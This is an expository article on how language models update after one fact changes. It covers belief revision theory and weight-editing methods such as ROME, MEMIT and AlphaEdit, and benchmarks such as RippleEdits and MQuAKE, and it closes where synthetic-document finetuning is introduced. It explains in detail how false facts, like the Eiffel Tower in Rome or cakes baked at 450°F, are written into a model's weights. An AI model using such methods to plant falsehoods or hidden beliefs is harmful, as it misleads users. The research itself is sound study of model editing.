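# Local Patching versus Global Updating in Language-Model Reasoning

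## What has to change when one fact changes

The facts a language model works with often change, as when a minister resigns, a meeting moves or a user corrects an earlier mistake. One change usually requires others, because plans, prices and explanations depend on the original fact. A local patch is a response that gets the changed fact right but keeps conclusions that followed from the old one. A global update revises every conclusion that has to change and leaves the rest alone.

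Philosophers and computer scientists have worked for decades on what else has to change when one fact changes, under the name of belief revision. The same problem arises in the study of causation, when people ask what would have happened if something had been different. Researchers test language models on it by changing a fact in a trained model, a question, a conversation or a document, and then asking the model about the consequences.

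### A concert moves to Sunday

A visitor plans to hear a concert in another town on Saturday evening. It ends at 22:00 and the last train home on a Saturday leaves at 23:00, so the visitor can sleep at home. The ticket costs £20 and the trains cost £12, so the trip costs £32. The visitor also plans to bring a coat, because the forecast for Saturday is cold and the hall has no heating. Then the organisers move the concert to Sunday, at the same time and price.

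The edited fact is the one statement that someone directly changes, adds or withdraws, in this case "The concert is on Sunday". The original world is the situation before the move, and the edited world is the situation in which the move and all its consequences hold. In the edited world, the last train leaves at 21:30, half an hour before the concert ends, so the visitor cannot get home that night, needs an £80 hotel room, and pays £112 in total.

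The day determines which timetable applies, and therefore when the last train leaves. Whether the visitor can return the same night depends on that time and when the concert ends. If they can't, they need a hotel, which adds to the total cost. Dependent conclusions are statements whose truth depends, directly or through other steps, on the edited fact. The four here are when the last train leaves, whether the visitor can return the same night, whether they need a hotel, and the total cost.

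Many of the facts behind the changed statements stay the same. Trains still leave at 23:00 on Saturdays, and the hotel already charged £80 a night before anyone needed a room. A correct answer must also keep two statements that the visitor will still rely on, the ticket price and the advice to bring a coat. The ticket price never depended on the day. The advice about the coat is harder to get right, because Saturday's forecast no longer supports it but the unheated hall is still reason enough.

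Four replies to the visitor, all of which quote the ticket at £20, show the ways this can go.

| Response | Reply to the visitor | Edited fact right (of 1) | Dependent conclusions revised (of 4) | Protected statements damaged (of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored edit | Saturday concert, last train 23:00, home that night, no hotel, £32; bring a coat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Local patch | Sunday concert, last train 23:00, home that night, no hotel, £32; bring a coat | 1 | 0 | 0 |
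| Over-retraction | Sunday concert, last train 21:30, no way home that night, hotel, £112; no coat, since the cold forecast was for Saturday | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Global update | Sunday concert, last train 21:30, no way home that night, hotel, £112; bring a coat for the unheated hall | 1 | 4 | 0 |

A tester who asked only for the day of the concert would give full marks to three of these replies. A model's propagation rate is the share of dependent conclusions needing revision that it correctly revises. This rate detects a local patch but doesn't distinguish it from an ignored edit, because both score zero. The two need different repairs, since a model that never registered the change may only need a clearer statement of it. Over-retraction, which means giving up a conclusion that still holds because it has other support, shows up only in the count of damaged statements. In the concert case, it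 would leave the visitor cold for the evening. If the model also declared the ticket price unknown, it could no longer give the total either.

In practice, a model may give the 21:30 train but still quote £32, having worked through one link of the chain and stopped. The propagation rate is then 1 of 4, but it needs careful interpretation because the four conclusions depend on one another. A model that gets the last train wrong but reasons correctly from there will get all four wrong, while one that only forgets to include the hotel in the total will score 3 of 4. The propagation rate therefore depends a good deal on which consequences the tester asks about and how far down the chain they are.

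### Where an old conclusion can come from

A spreadsheet would update the concert total automatically, because the cell for the total holds a formula that runs again whenever a cell it depends on changes. A language model has no such cell, and explaining what it has instead requires a few terms.

A language model's weights are the numbers inside it, often many billions of them. Training uses a huge body of text to adjust these numbers repeatedly so that the model's predictions improve. The weights then normally stay fixed while people use the model. What a model can state from its weights alone, such as the capital of France, is its parametric knowledge. The weights contain no line about France that someone could overwrite, which is why changing one fact in them is a research problem.

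The prompt is the text a model receives when someone uses it, which consists of instructions, the question, any documents, and the conversation so far. Attention connects the parts of this text. At each piece of text, the model computes how much weight to give every earlier piece and mixes in information from them accordingly. This lets "the concert" in the last line pick up "Sunday" from ten lines above, but also "Saturday" from twelve lines above. Attention has no built-in way to mark a statement that a later one has replaced, so a model has to learn during training to discount it.

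A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The model predicts each piece of text from the text so far, so an early mistake becomes part of the input for every later step.

An outdated conclusion can therefore enter the answer from three sources. The first is parametric knowledge. If the concert is a famous festival that has opened on a Saturday for thirty years, the weights may favour Saturday whatever the prompt contains. The second is earlier text in the prompt, such as the visitor's original itinerary, which still has "total: £32" in it above the correction. The third is the model's own earlier output. Before the correction, the model may have told the visitor that they would be home by midnight, or written this in its chain of thought. That statement is now also in the prompt, but it is a conclusion that adds no new evidence, and the reasons for it may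 not appear there.

Identifying the source responsible is useful because deleting the old itinerary doesn't change the model's weights. Experimenters can separate the sources to some extent. Using an invented concert rules out parametric knowledge of that concert, though the weights may still encode a general expectation that trains run late at weekends. Starting a fresh conversation removes the earlier answer.

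### Theories of a correct update

The scores in the table can only be calculated if we know which conclusions should change. This is easy for the concert, because the story gives the reason for everything. Several theories propose general rules for what should change, but the rules differ in ways that matter for testing.

Truth maintenance systems, which the computer scientist Jon Doyle developed in 1979, store each belief with the reasons for it. The program holds a belief only while at least one complete set of reasons supports it. When a fact changes, the program rechecks the conclusions that depend on it, then the conclusions that depend on those, until nothing more changes. In the concert example, it removes the 23:00 train, whose only support was the Saturday date, and adds the 21:30 train from the Sunday timetable. It also removes the forecast as a reason for the coat, but keeps the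 coat because the hall is still unheated.

The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, in an introduction to the field, *Belief Revision* (1992), classes approaches that keep track of justifications as foundations theories. He contrasts them with coherence theories, which disregard where a belief came from and ask for the smallest change that leaves the whole set consistent. The best-known coherence theory is AGM, after the initials of Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985), in *On the logic of theory change*. It represents what someone believes as a set of sentences, K, that already contains everything that follows logically from it. Contraction takes a sentence out of K and adds nothing. Revision puts a sentence in and removes whatever is necessary to keep the set consistent. One standard definition builds revision from contraction:

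K \* p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

That is, to revise by p, first withdraw "not p", then add p and its consequences.

The concert example shows the difference between withdrawing a belief and revising it. If the organisers announce a move to Sunday, the visitor should revise, and conclude that there is no train home. If they announce only that Saturday is off and a new date will follow, the visitor should contract, which means withdrawing the belief about Saturday without replacing it. The visitor then can't tell whether a hotel is necessary, and a model that books one has inferred too much. Experiments that withdraw a premise mid-conversation test this second situation.

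AGM does not, however, produce the scores in the table, as an example from Gärdenfors shows. A database contains four statements: all European swans are white, the bird in the trap is a swan, the bird comes from Sweden, and Sweden is part of Europe. Together they imply that the bird is white. If the bird turns out to be black, at least one of the four statements has to go, but logic does not determine which. A model could similarly keep the train home, accept the concert's move to Sunday, and restore consistency by deciding that the music must end at 21:00. Its reply would contain no contradiction. To choose what to give up, AGM needs somebody to rank beliefs by how useful they are for explaining other things. The least useful go first, so a general law normally outlasts a single observation.

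The AGM postulates also allow a person to give up more beliefs than necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes a rule that satisfies the postulates even though, whenever a new sentence contradicts the old set, the person discards everything except the new sentence and what follows from it. Under this rule, the visitor who learns that the concert is on Sunday would forget the price of the ticket and the name of the band. Later theorists added conditions that protect beliefs unrelated to the new information. In an experiment, counting the unrelated statements that an update damages serves the same purpose.

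A related theory uses belief bases, which contain only the beliefs a person holds independently of any others. All other beliefs are derived, and are dropped automatically when the beliefs that support them are dropped. This restores some of the information that truth maintenance records, and it shows how much the reasons for a belief matter. In the encyclopedia's example, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently. Bob derives the second from the first, because he believes that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. When both learn that the party will not support it, Abe still expects Smith to vote for the subsidy, while Bob now expects her to vote against it. Both have updated correctly, even though they started with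 the same beliefs and accepted the same news.

A model's statements before a change are therefore not enough to determine what its statements should be afterwards. If a prompt gives the coat advice without a reason, a tester cannot fairly penalize a model for dropping it.

The third theory concerns causes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl represents a situation as a set of equations, each of which computes one quantity from its causes plus some background factor that the model does not explain. To find out what would have happened if one quantity had been different, one infers the background from what actually occurred, makes the change, and recomputes. Von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, work through a small case. Let

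X = U₁, Y = X + U₂, Z = X + Y + U₃

where the U's are the background factors. Observation gives X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, so the background must be U₁ = 1, U₂ = 1 and U₃ = −1. Now suppose Y had been 3. In Pearl's method one deletes the equation for Y, writes 3 in its place, and keeps the background. X stays at 1, because Y is not among its causes, and Z becomes 1 + 3 − 1 = 3.

The concert story requires little of the inference step because it states every price. If the visitor had mentioned only a £20 ticket and a £32 total, a model would have to work out that the trains cost £12 before moving the concert and adding the hotel. In *Executable Counterfactuals*, Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) turn the three steps into short computer programs for testing models.

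Pearl's method recomputes everything downstream of the change and leaves the rest as it was, as a global update requires. The advice about the coat depends on the day through the forecast, so the method recomputes it and gets the same result. A conclusion can therefore depend on the edited fact without having to change, and a model that misses this distinction will retract conclusions that still hold.

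### When more than one update is right

Deleting the equation for Y assumes that something outside the system set Y to 3. Sometimes people mean instead that Y came out as 3 in the ordinary way, in which case something earlier must have been different too. This reading, which philosophers call backtracking, keeps every equation and lets the background conditions vary.

In the example of von Kügelgen and colleagues, X + U₂ must now equal 3, which infinitely many pairs of values satisfy. If only U₂ changes, Z stays at 3. If only X changes, X becomes 2 and Z becomes 4. If X and U₂ change by the same amount, Z becomes 3.5. Choosing among these requires a measure of which background is closest to the real one, and different measures give different answers. People seem to switch between the readings. In psychological experiments that von Kügelgen and colleagues review, participants backtracked more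 often when the experimenter asked about the causes of the imagined change, and mostly did not when asked directly about its effects.

Small differences in wording can determine what else has to change when one fact changes. In *CoBe*, a test of how models edit stories, Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues use an old example from philosophy: if Oswald had not shot Kennedy, Kennedy would have lived; but if Oswald did not shoot Kennedy, someone else did.

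In the concert example, the correct updates depend on why the date changed. If the organisers simply picked another day, the table is correct. If they moved the concert because the hall was double-booked, they may have changed the hall as well, and the new one may have heating. A model that dropped the coat advice for that reason would be speculating, but it would not be making the mistake listed in the table as over-retraction. Testers can avoid this ambiguity by stating what stays fixed.

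It can also be unclear whether the world changed or only someone's information about it. *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*, a chapter by Katsuno and Mendelzon in a 1992 volume edited by Gärdenfors, reserves "update" for a change in the world and "revision" for new information about a world that has stayed the same. The phrase "global update" covers both. The encyclopedia gives the example of a table that holds either a book or a magazine, but not both. Learning that the table holds a book rules out the magazine, but learning that someone has since put a book there does not, because the magazine may be lying next to it. In the concert example, a visitor who misread the poster and one whose concert moved both need a hotel, but only the first has reason to recheck the ticket price, if it came from the same hasty reading.

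*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) describes problems that arise when researchers change facts in a model's weights. One is that a new fact may be consistent with several possible worlds. Suppose a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, so it is unclear what nationality the model should then give for Obama. The same problem arises when an edit only denies a fact. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, there is little reason to prefer any one of the many other possible addresses.

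An edit such as "the Space Needle is in London" typically comes with no source or surrounding conversation, and a sensible person would want both before deciding what else to believe. The model may even be right to reject the edit, in which case ignoring it is not a failure. Hase and colleagues point out that developers want models to accept corrections from people they trust and resist false claims from people they do not trust, and that editing tests do not distinguish the two.

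Updating a fact also requires deciding when to stop tracing its consequences. A person who learns something surprising thinks through the more likely consequences and then moves on to other things, and Hase and colleagues note that a model working towards other goals would face the same trade-off. The concert story has only four consequences to check, but those of a fact about a country or a famous building have no obvious end, so any test of such a fact covers only a sample of them.

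A tester can still ask about consequences that are certain given what the prompt states, or build a small world in which even the uncertain consequences have exact probabilities. Hase and colleagues took the second approach. They generated text from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and built in tendencies, such as making some occupations more likely depending on where a person studied. They trained a small language model with 83 million weights from scratch on this text. They also fitted a statistical model that counts what the text contains and applies the rules of probability. They used this second model to calculate the right answers, including how much each belief should change when strong evidence for a new fact arrives.

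In one case, a person's place of study was changed from "scions" to San Salvador University. Under the statistical model, this should have shifted her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The language model learned the new university but did not change the occupation. It did not even assign a high probability to the statement that the sentence about the university is true.

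Some edits should also have changed the answer to a related question about the same person or thing. After those edits, the language model gave the edited fact correctly 100% of the time and the related fact 1% of the time. Before the edits, its answers to the related questions had matched the statistical model's 97% of the time. Its accuracy on questions about other people and things went from 91% to 90% for one kind of question and stayed at 98% for the other. On the three measures from the concert example, this is close to a pure local patch.

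The model was tiny even by the standards of 2024, and it had never properly learned what "and", "or" and "not" mean. Hase and colleagues say a larger one might do better, but their explanation for the failure does not depend on size. They made each edit by training the model a little further on the new sentence, which raises the probability of those words following that opening. Ordinary training works the same way on a fixed body of text, and it never requires a model to work out what else must change when a fact does. Hase and colleagues therefore see little reason to expect that a few more steps of it would revise everything connected with the fact.

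## Editing a fact in the model's weights: the Eiffel Tower moved to Rome

Some methods look for the place in the weights where the model retrieves a fact and change only that place, instead of training the model further on the new sentence, as Hase and colleagues did. The best known of these locate-and-edit methods is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), from *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT* (2022) by Meng, Bau and colleagues. They used it to change the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome in GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with 6 billion weights. When they asked how to get to the tower from Berlin, the edited model's answer was to take a train to Rome, and when they asked what stood opposite the tower, the answer was the Vatican. These answers look like the result of a global update, since the edit included nothing about trains or the Vatican, but later in 2022 another tester found prompts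 for which the edited model's output still put the tower in Paris.

### How ROME changes a fact

A model like GPT-J, which has 28 layers, splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through each layer in turn. Every token has a hidden state, a list of numbers that each layer updates. Attention adds information from earlier tokens to this state, and a feed-forward module adds the result of a calculation on that token's state alone. The last token's state after the final layer determines the next word.

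To find where facts enter this process, Meng and colleagues ran a smaller model, GPT-2 XL, on the same statement twice. In the second run, they added noise to the tokens that name the subject, so the model lost the right answer. They then restored hidden states from the first run one at a time and recorded which of them brought the answer back. Across 1,000 statements, these states were concentrated in two places. One was the last token before the answer, in the late layers, as expected. The other was the last token of the subject's name, in the middle layers, where the effect came mainly from the feed-forward modules.

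Meng and colleagues concluded that such a module works as a key-value store. The key is a pattern of numbers that identifies the subject, and the value it returns contains what the model has learned about that subject. Attention later copies this information to the end of the sentence, where the model uses it. They also proposed that a fact could be stored equally well in any of the middle layers, which matters for multi-hop questions, whose answers require chaining two or more facts.

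ROME makes the edit in three steps. The first is to find the tower's key, k, by running the model on "Eiffel Tower" after a few dozen short random texts and averaging the module's internal activity at the last token of the name. The second is to find a new value, v. A search tries out lists of numbers in place of the module's output until "Rome" becomes the likely continuation of a sentence about the tower's location. The search also penalizes changes to how the model completes "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the tower remains a tower. The third step changes one weight matrix so that k returns v:

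W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

W and W′ are the module's second weight matrix before and after the edit. C equals KKᵀ, where each column of K is the key for a piece of ordinary text, so C reflects which directions other keys use most. Its inverse, C⁻¹, makes the change smaller in those directions. The superscript ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. Λ is the difference between the new value and the module's current one, divided by a scaling factor.

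Multiplying W′ by k gives Wk + (v − Wk), which is v, as intended. For any other key q, the module returns

W′q = Wq + (v − Wk) × [(C⁻¹k)ᵀq / (C⁻¹k)ᵀk]

The fraction in square brackets measures how much q overlaps with the tower's key. Suppose k is (1, 0) and C is the identity matrix, so it drops out. A key of (0.9, 0.3) then receives 90% of the change, and a key of (0, 1) receives none. The method is called "rank-one" because the module adds a multiple of the same column for every input.

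The edit therefore affects a question only if the question produces a key close to the subject's at the layer that ROME changed. The key also contains nothing about location, so a question about the tower's height produces the same key and gets the same altered value. A question about landmarks in Paris may not produce that key.

Meng and colleagues listed consistency with related facts among the requirements for a good edit. Their test set, CounterFact, has 21,919 false facts and checks for this consistency mostly with paraphrases, such as asking where to book a flight to visit the tower. It also checks that neighbouring facts don't change, such as the Louvre being in Paris. ROME does well on these checks. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied ROME to layer 5 of GPT-J for 100 CounterFact edits. The new answer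 became more probable than the old one for every edited statement and for 99.5% of paraphrases, and the old answer remained more probable for 76.3% of neighbouring facts.

### The tower without its name

Thibodeau (2022), in the LessWrong post *But is it really in Rome*, repeated the Eiffel Tower edit and left the tower's name out of the prompt. The edited model named the Colosseum when asked to complete a sentence about the famous tower in Rome. It still named the Eiffel Tower when the sentence was about the famous tower in Paris, and once it then added that the tower was in Rome.

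Descriptions of people gave similar results. After an edit changed Jeff Bezos's mother tongue from English to French, the model output French whenever the prompt contained his name, but Spanish when the prompt called him "the founder of Amazon". After another edit changed the French actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English, the model output English for her name but still output French when the prompt described her as the lead actress of one of her films. Thibodeau chose these examples by hand, most of them from GPT-2, and warns that results varied with the prompt. The examples are still what we would expect from the formula, because a description produces a different key from a name.

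Even the successful outputs may not show that the model reasoned from the edited fact. After an edit changed Bezos's mother tongue to French, the model wrote that he was born and raised in Paris and had a French wife, none of which follows from speaking French. Meng and colleagues had noticed that edited models fill in plausible facts without evidence. The Bezos edit may simply make everything associated with France more likely, and the Eiffel Tower edit may do the same for Rome. In that case, the model would mention the Vatican whether or not it had worked out what stands near the tower.

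### Testing the consequences of an edit

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) measures this more systematically with RippleEdits, a benchmark of about 5,000 edits. Some are recent facts that a model would not have learned, and others are false statements about obscure or popular subjects. Each comes with around 20 questions about facts at most two steps from the edit, generated from Wikidata and sorted by six criteria. The paper's running example gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

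| Criterion | Question after the edit | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Prince, because the relation runs both ways |
| Compositionality I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Carminowe's profession is now a right answer |
| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Carminowe is now one of them, because Prince founded it |
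| Subject aliasing | Who is the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Carminowe, because this is Prince's full name |
| Preservation | Who is Prince's sibling, apart from Carminowe? | Still Tyka Nelson |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same person as before |

The first four criteria test propagation, and the last two test for damage. Cohen and colleagues scored only edits that had taken hold and only questions that the model could answer beforehand, so the failures can't be due to unsuccessful edits or missing background facts. They tested ROME and two other editors on models with 1.5 to 20 billion weights. MEMIT extends ROME to many facts and several layers, and MEND trains a second network to adjust each update. Average accuracy ranged from 38% to 66%.

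The models scored at least 86.8% on the aliasing test in every setting. Scores on logical generalization varied far more. ROME on GPT-J scored 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones, possibly because changing a fact about a famous subject affects many more other facts. *RIPPLECOT* (Zhao et al., 2024) describes the two-hop questions as the hardest in the benchmark. On GPT-2 that is true for MEND, which scored 17.0% and 13.6% on the two kinds of two-hop question (composition) and 39.1% on logical generalization. But ROME scored nearly 38% on both kinds and 26.5% on logical generalization.

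An edited model can score low on RippleEdits even when the edit was not a local patch. Cohen and colleagues read 200 wrong answers from each of three models edited with ROME. Depending on the model, between 20.5% and 27% of these answers repeated what was correct before the edit. In the rest, the model gave some other wrong answer, produced unrelated text, or said something like "unknown", so the edit had often disturbed a dependent conclusion without correcting it.

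Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) focused on multi-hop questions in *MQuAKE*. If Rishi Sunak replaces Boris Johnson as British prime minister, for example, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" must also change. The researchers took chains of two to four facts from Wikidata, kept only those in which GPT-J could recall each fact separately, and changed one, some or all of the facts in each chain. In one example, the creator of *WALL-E* becomes James Watt, and his employer, the University of Glasgow, moves to Beijing. A model that combines the two edits should then answer that the creator's employer is headquartered in Beijing.

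After editing with ROME, GPT-J recalled 88.3% of the edited facts. For 84.6% of the chains, it could state every fact when asked about each separately. It correctly answered 7.4% of the multi-hop questions, even though Zhong and colleagues worded each question three ways and required only one correct answer. Before editing, it had correctly answered 40.5% of the original questions. Vicuna-7B, a 2023 model, recalled 99.7% of the ROME edits and correctly answered 6.9% of the multi-hop questions.

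MQuAKE questions spell out every link in the chain, which people's questions seldom do. In *Propagation and Pitfalls* (2024), Hua, Guo and colleagues introduced ReCoE, a set of 5,037 questions in which the model has to work out for itself which facts it needs. The questions cover six kinds of reasoning:

- superlatives, such as the largest city in British Columbia
- comparisons, such as which of two hockey teams has won more championships
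- sorting, such as putting three cities in order of size
- counting, such as the number of Beethoven's symphonies
- aggregation, such as the total number of states and provinces in North America
- subtraction, such as how many more provinces Mexico has than Canada

For the first three kinds, Hua and colleagues swapped facts between the right answer and a wrong one, for example by exchanging the two hockey teams' records. For the others, they changed the quantities. They then edited Tülu models with up to 33 billion weights, using MEMIT or further training. Scores were low throughout and close to zero for some kinds of question.

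The models' chains of thought suggest several reasons why edits failed to propagate. Sometimes the edit to an individual fact failed. All the editing methods also made models less likely to bring up the relevant facts while reasoning, and MEMIT often left the reasoning itself incoherent. In one example, an edit moves Pidgeon Island from Antarctica to Asia, and the question is whether the island is on the same continent as China. The edited model wrote that Asia includes Australia, never mentioned the island, and concluded "yes". This answer is correct in the edited world, so a test that scored only final answers would have counted it as successful propagation.

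### Why the second hop can miss the edit

The order in which a model performs its lookups may explain part of the failure on multi-hop questions. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) studied how unedited models complete phrases such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model must first identify the performer as John Lennon, then look up his spouse, Yoko Ono. The paper found that the first step happens in early layers and that the second begins only afterward, in later layers. The model goes through its layers once for each new token, so it may identify Lennon only after passing the layers that hold the facts about his marriage.

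Suppose ROME edits the second fact in the chain at layer 5. If the question names the subject, the key appears at layer 5 and the lookup works. If the model has to identify the subject first and does so at layer 9, the key appears too late. On this account, an edit to the first fact belongs in an early layer and an edit to the second in a late one, rather than in any middle layer.

He and colleagues tested this directly on GPT-J, with 240 two-hop questions in which the edit changed the first fact and 359 in which it changed the second. They prompted the model to answer without written reasoning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first for a reworded question about the edited fact alone and then for the two-hop question.

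| Layers edited | First fact edited: asked alone | First fact edited: two-hop question | Second fact edited: asked alone | Second fact edited: two-hop question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5 | 28.3 | 79.7 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 89.6 | 22.5 | 72.1 | 6.7 |
| 15 | 72.5 | 14.2 | 52.6 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 31.7 | 3.3 | 28.1 | 10.0 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 97.5 | 23.3 | 91.6 | 39.8 |

Both two-hop columns move in the predicted direction, but the edits to the second fact are better evidence. Edits to the first fact work worse in later layers even when He and colleagues ask for the fact alone, so the fall in the two-hop score from 28.3% to 3.3% may have little to do with the order of lookups. Edits to the second fact also become harder to recall in later layers, yet the two-hop score rises from 3.9% to 10.0%, which is difficult to explain unless the layer matters.

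However, the order of lookups cannot be the whole explanation. With the first fact edited at layer 5, the model gave the edited fact 92.5% of the time and the unedited second fact 90.8%, but combined them only 28.3% of the time.

He and colleagues then wrote copies of the same edit into six layers, so that a late lookup would still reach one of them. This raised the average two-hop score from 16.1% for layer 5 alone to 31.6%. All of the gain came from edits to the second fact, as the account predicts. But the share of neighbouring facts in CounterFact that kept their old answers fell from 76.3% to 17.0%, and the model's text became highly repetitive. This damage may have caused some of the gain. If an edit moves the Burj Khalifa to Spain, the right answer to the two-hop question about the world's tallest building is also Spain. A model that now puts most buildings in Spain will get it right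 without chaining the two facts.

A written chain of thought should solve the problem of late lookups, because once the model has written "John Lennon", the name is part of the text and the next lookup can start again from the first layer. In the experiments of Zhong and colleagues, prompting GPT-J to reason in writing raised its score after ROME edits from 7.4% to 19.9%. This was still only about half the unedited model's score of 39.5% with the same kind of prompt. The lapses in recall and coherence that Hua and colleagues observed could explain some of the remaining gap.

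The related 2024 paper *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, by Qin and colleagues, looks at the weights as a whole. A statement's gradient is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make that statement more probable. An edit is more likely to carry over to a related fact when the gradients for the two facts point in similar directions. The gradients often differ for negated statements or the same fact in another language, and edits tend not to carry over in those cases. The finding is a correlation, but it suggests that whether an edit carries over depends on how the model happens to store the two facts, which need not match how one follows from the other.

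These results are weaker evidence about ordinary reasoning than the low scores might suggest. Biran and colleagues did study unedited models, and GPT-J scored 40.5% before any editing on questions for which it knew every fact. Models of that generation often failed to chain two facts without writing out the steps, whether or not one of the facts had been edited. The further fall to 7.4% reflects how ROME writes a fact, at one layer and under one key. Training probably stores a famous fact more widely, since the fact appears in the training data in many wordings and from both directions.

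The same models also do better when the prompt states the change. When Cohen and colleagues left the weights of LLaMA-7B unchanged and began each question with "Imagine that" followed by the new fact, accuracy was 29 points higher than with ROME. The model could evidently derive more consequences of the new fact than it did after the edit. Every model these researchers edited was also small by 2026 standards, with at most 33 billion weights.

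### Editors in 2025 and 2026

Newer editing methods do more to protect a model's existing knowledge. AlphaEdit (2025) collects the keys for many existing facts in a matrix K₀ and allows only weight changes Δ for which ΔK₀ = 0, so the module returns the same values as before for those keys. *SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) goes further and restricts k and v themselves. It removes from the key the features that many subjects share, such as being a proper noun, and confines the change in the hidden state to two directions, one for the old answer and one for the new. On CounterFact and another standard benchmark, SUIT preserved unedited facts much better than AlphaEdit without making the edits less successful.

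An editor that protects a model's knowledge in general may still damage the facts closest to an edit. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, scored five editors on GPT-J with RippleEdits. AlphaEdit had a propagation rate of 66.8%, compared with 60.5% for ROME. But AlphaEdit also damaged 71.2% of the nearby facts that the model had known and that should have stayed the same, compared with 65.9% for ROME. GLAME, an editor that uses a graph of related facts, did best on both measures, with 68.2% propagation and 54.5% damage.

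AlphaEdit's constraint could hardly have prevented this. Lionel Messi's nationality and his team share a key, because the key identifies only Messi. If K₀ included that key, the rule ΔK₀ = 0 would block the edit to his team, but if K₀ leaves it out, the rule does not protect his nationality from the edit.

The old fact can also survive in the model's answers about related things. *ThinkEval* (Baser, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2025) gives the example of an edit that moves Harry Potter from Hogwarts to Ilvermorny, another school of magic. A direct question about his school may get the new answer. But if the model still places him in Gryffindor, and Gryffindor at Hogwarts, a short series of questions leads back to the old school.

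To measure this, they asked models to explain their answers step by step, extracted the individual facts, and had people correct the list. They then linked the facts into chains of up to five questions, each building on the previous answer. The set has 1,406 samples, most starting from MQuAKE facts. They tested five editors, including ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, on three models with up to 8 billion weights. In their detailed study of AlphaEdit, the original fact remained deducible in over 80% of samples.

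How serious this is depends on the purpose of the edit. An edit meant to remove private information has failed if five easy questions recover it. For an update, it is less clear which link should have changed, since Harry could have left Hogwarts or never gone there. Either way, asking the questions one at a time avoids the problem of late lookups, because each answer is in the text before the next question. The remaining problem is that neighbouring facts still fit the original world.

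PropMEND (Liu, Durrett and Choi, 2025) is one of three recent methods that try to make an edit propagate. It builds on MEND, which trains a second network to turn the gradient for a new fact into a better update. MEND's training objective is for the edited model to answer paraphrases of the fact. PropMEND changes that objective to answering questions about the fact's consequences.

Liu and colleagues found a flaw in RippleEdits. For 31.9% of the propagation questions in their test set, the answer appears word for word in the edit. For example, when the edit gives Prince a sibling called Nicholas Carminowe, the right answer to a question about the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records is also Nicholas Carminowe, so a model can answer correctly by repeating the name. The answer appears in the edit for nearly half (1,373 of 2,959) of the questions that test whether a conclusion has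 changed.

A single average over both groups of questions would have shown a large improvement in propagation where there was none. Before any edit, a 1-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2 correctly answered 11.6% of the questions with word-for-word answers and 9.2% of the others. Further training of the whole model on each new fact raised the first figure to 76.0% and lowered the second to 7.8%.

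PropMEND scored 75.7% on the easier group and 22.4% on the harder one, where the best earlier editor scored 12.7%. Putting the new fact in the prompt also gave 22.4%. Some of the remaining errors are not evidence of failed propagation, because many questions concern obscure people, and so small a model knows little about them. Liu and colleagues therefore made a second test about well-known places and people. PropMEND scored 64.0% when the kinds of relation and the names were familiar from its training, and 17.7% when both were new. The network had apparently learned to propagate along particular relations more than to propagate in general.

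ChainEdit, by Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025), works out an edit's consequences before making it. It extracts rules from Wikidata, such as that the first lady of the United States is the president's spouse, and keeps those the language model rates as generally true. When someone changes who is president, the program applies the rule, queries the model for the new president's spouse, and updates the first lady to match. With MEMIT on Llama-3-8B, this raised the logical generalization score on RippleEdits from 18.6% to 58.7%. The score for two-hop questions rose only from 34.3% to 37.4%, and the share of successful edits fell from 99.8% to 90.0%.

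Like a truth maintenance system, ChainEdit keeps the rules outside the model and uses them to decide what else to change. The edited model has several changed facts but no connection between them that would update one when another changes. The method also covers only the consequences its rules describe, and Dong and colleagues looked for rules about the relations that appear in the benchmark. Some rules allow more than one possible change. If two people become siblings, either could take the other's father, and ChainEdit records both options for a user to choose from.

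The 2026 method by Huang and colleagues also uses rules to list the facts that should change, and it lists nearby facts that should not. It then chooses the new values for all the edits together. Facts with similar keys receive similar values where possible, since one matrix has to produce them all, and the method limits changes under keys that overlap with those of protected facts. It skips the edit if the planned values would no longer produce the intended answers. The method improved both propagation and preservation on RippleEdits by at least 7.0%.

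## Teaching a false fact through documents: the cake baked at 450°F

Rule-based methods like these work out an edit's consequences one fact at a time. Synthetic document finetuning instead describes the edited world in ordinary prose. A language model writes thousands of documents in which the edited fact is true, and researchers then train a second model to predict their text, much as it was first trained on text from the web. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used this method to teach Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F (about 230°C). The usual temperature is 350°F (about 175°C). When asked to estimate what bakeries spend on equipment maintenance, the trained model reasoned from the higher temperature. Maintenance spending is much further from the edited fact than the two steps that RippleEdits covers.

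### Writing the edited world

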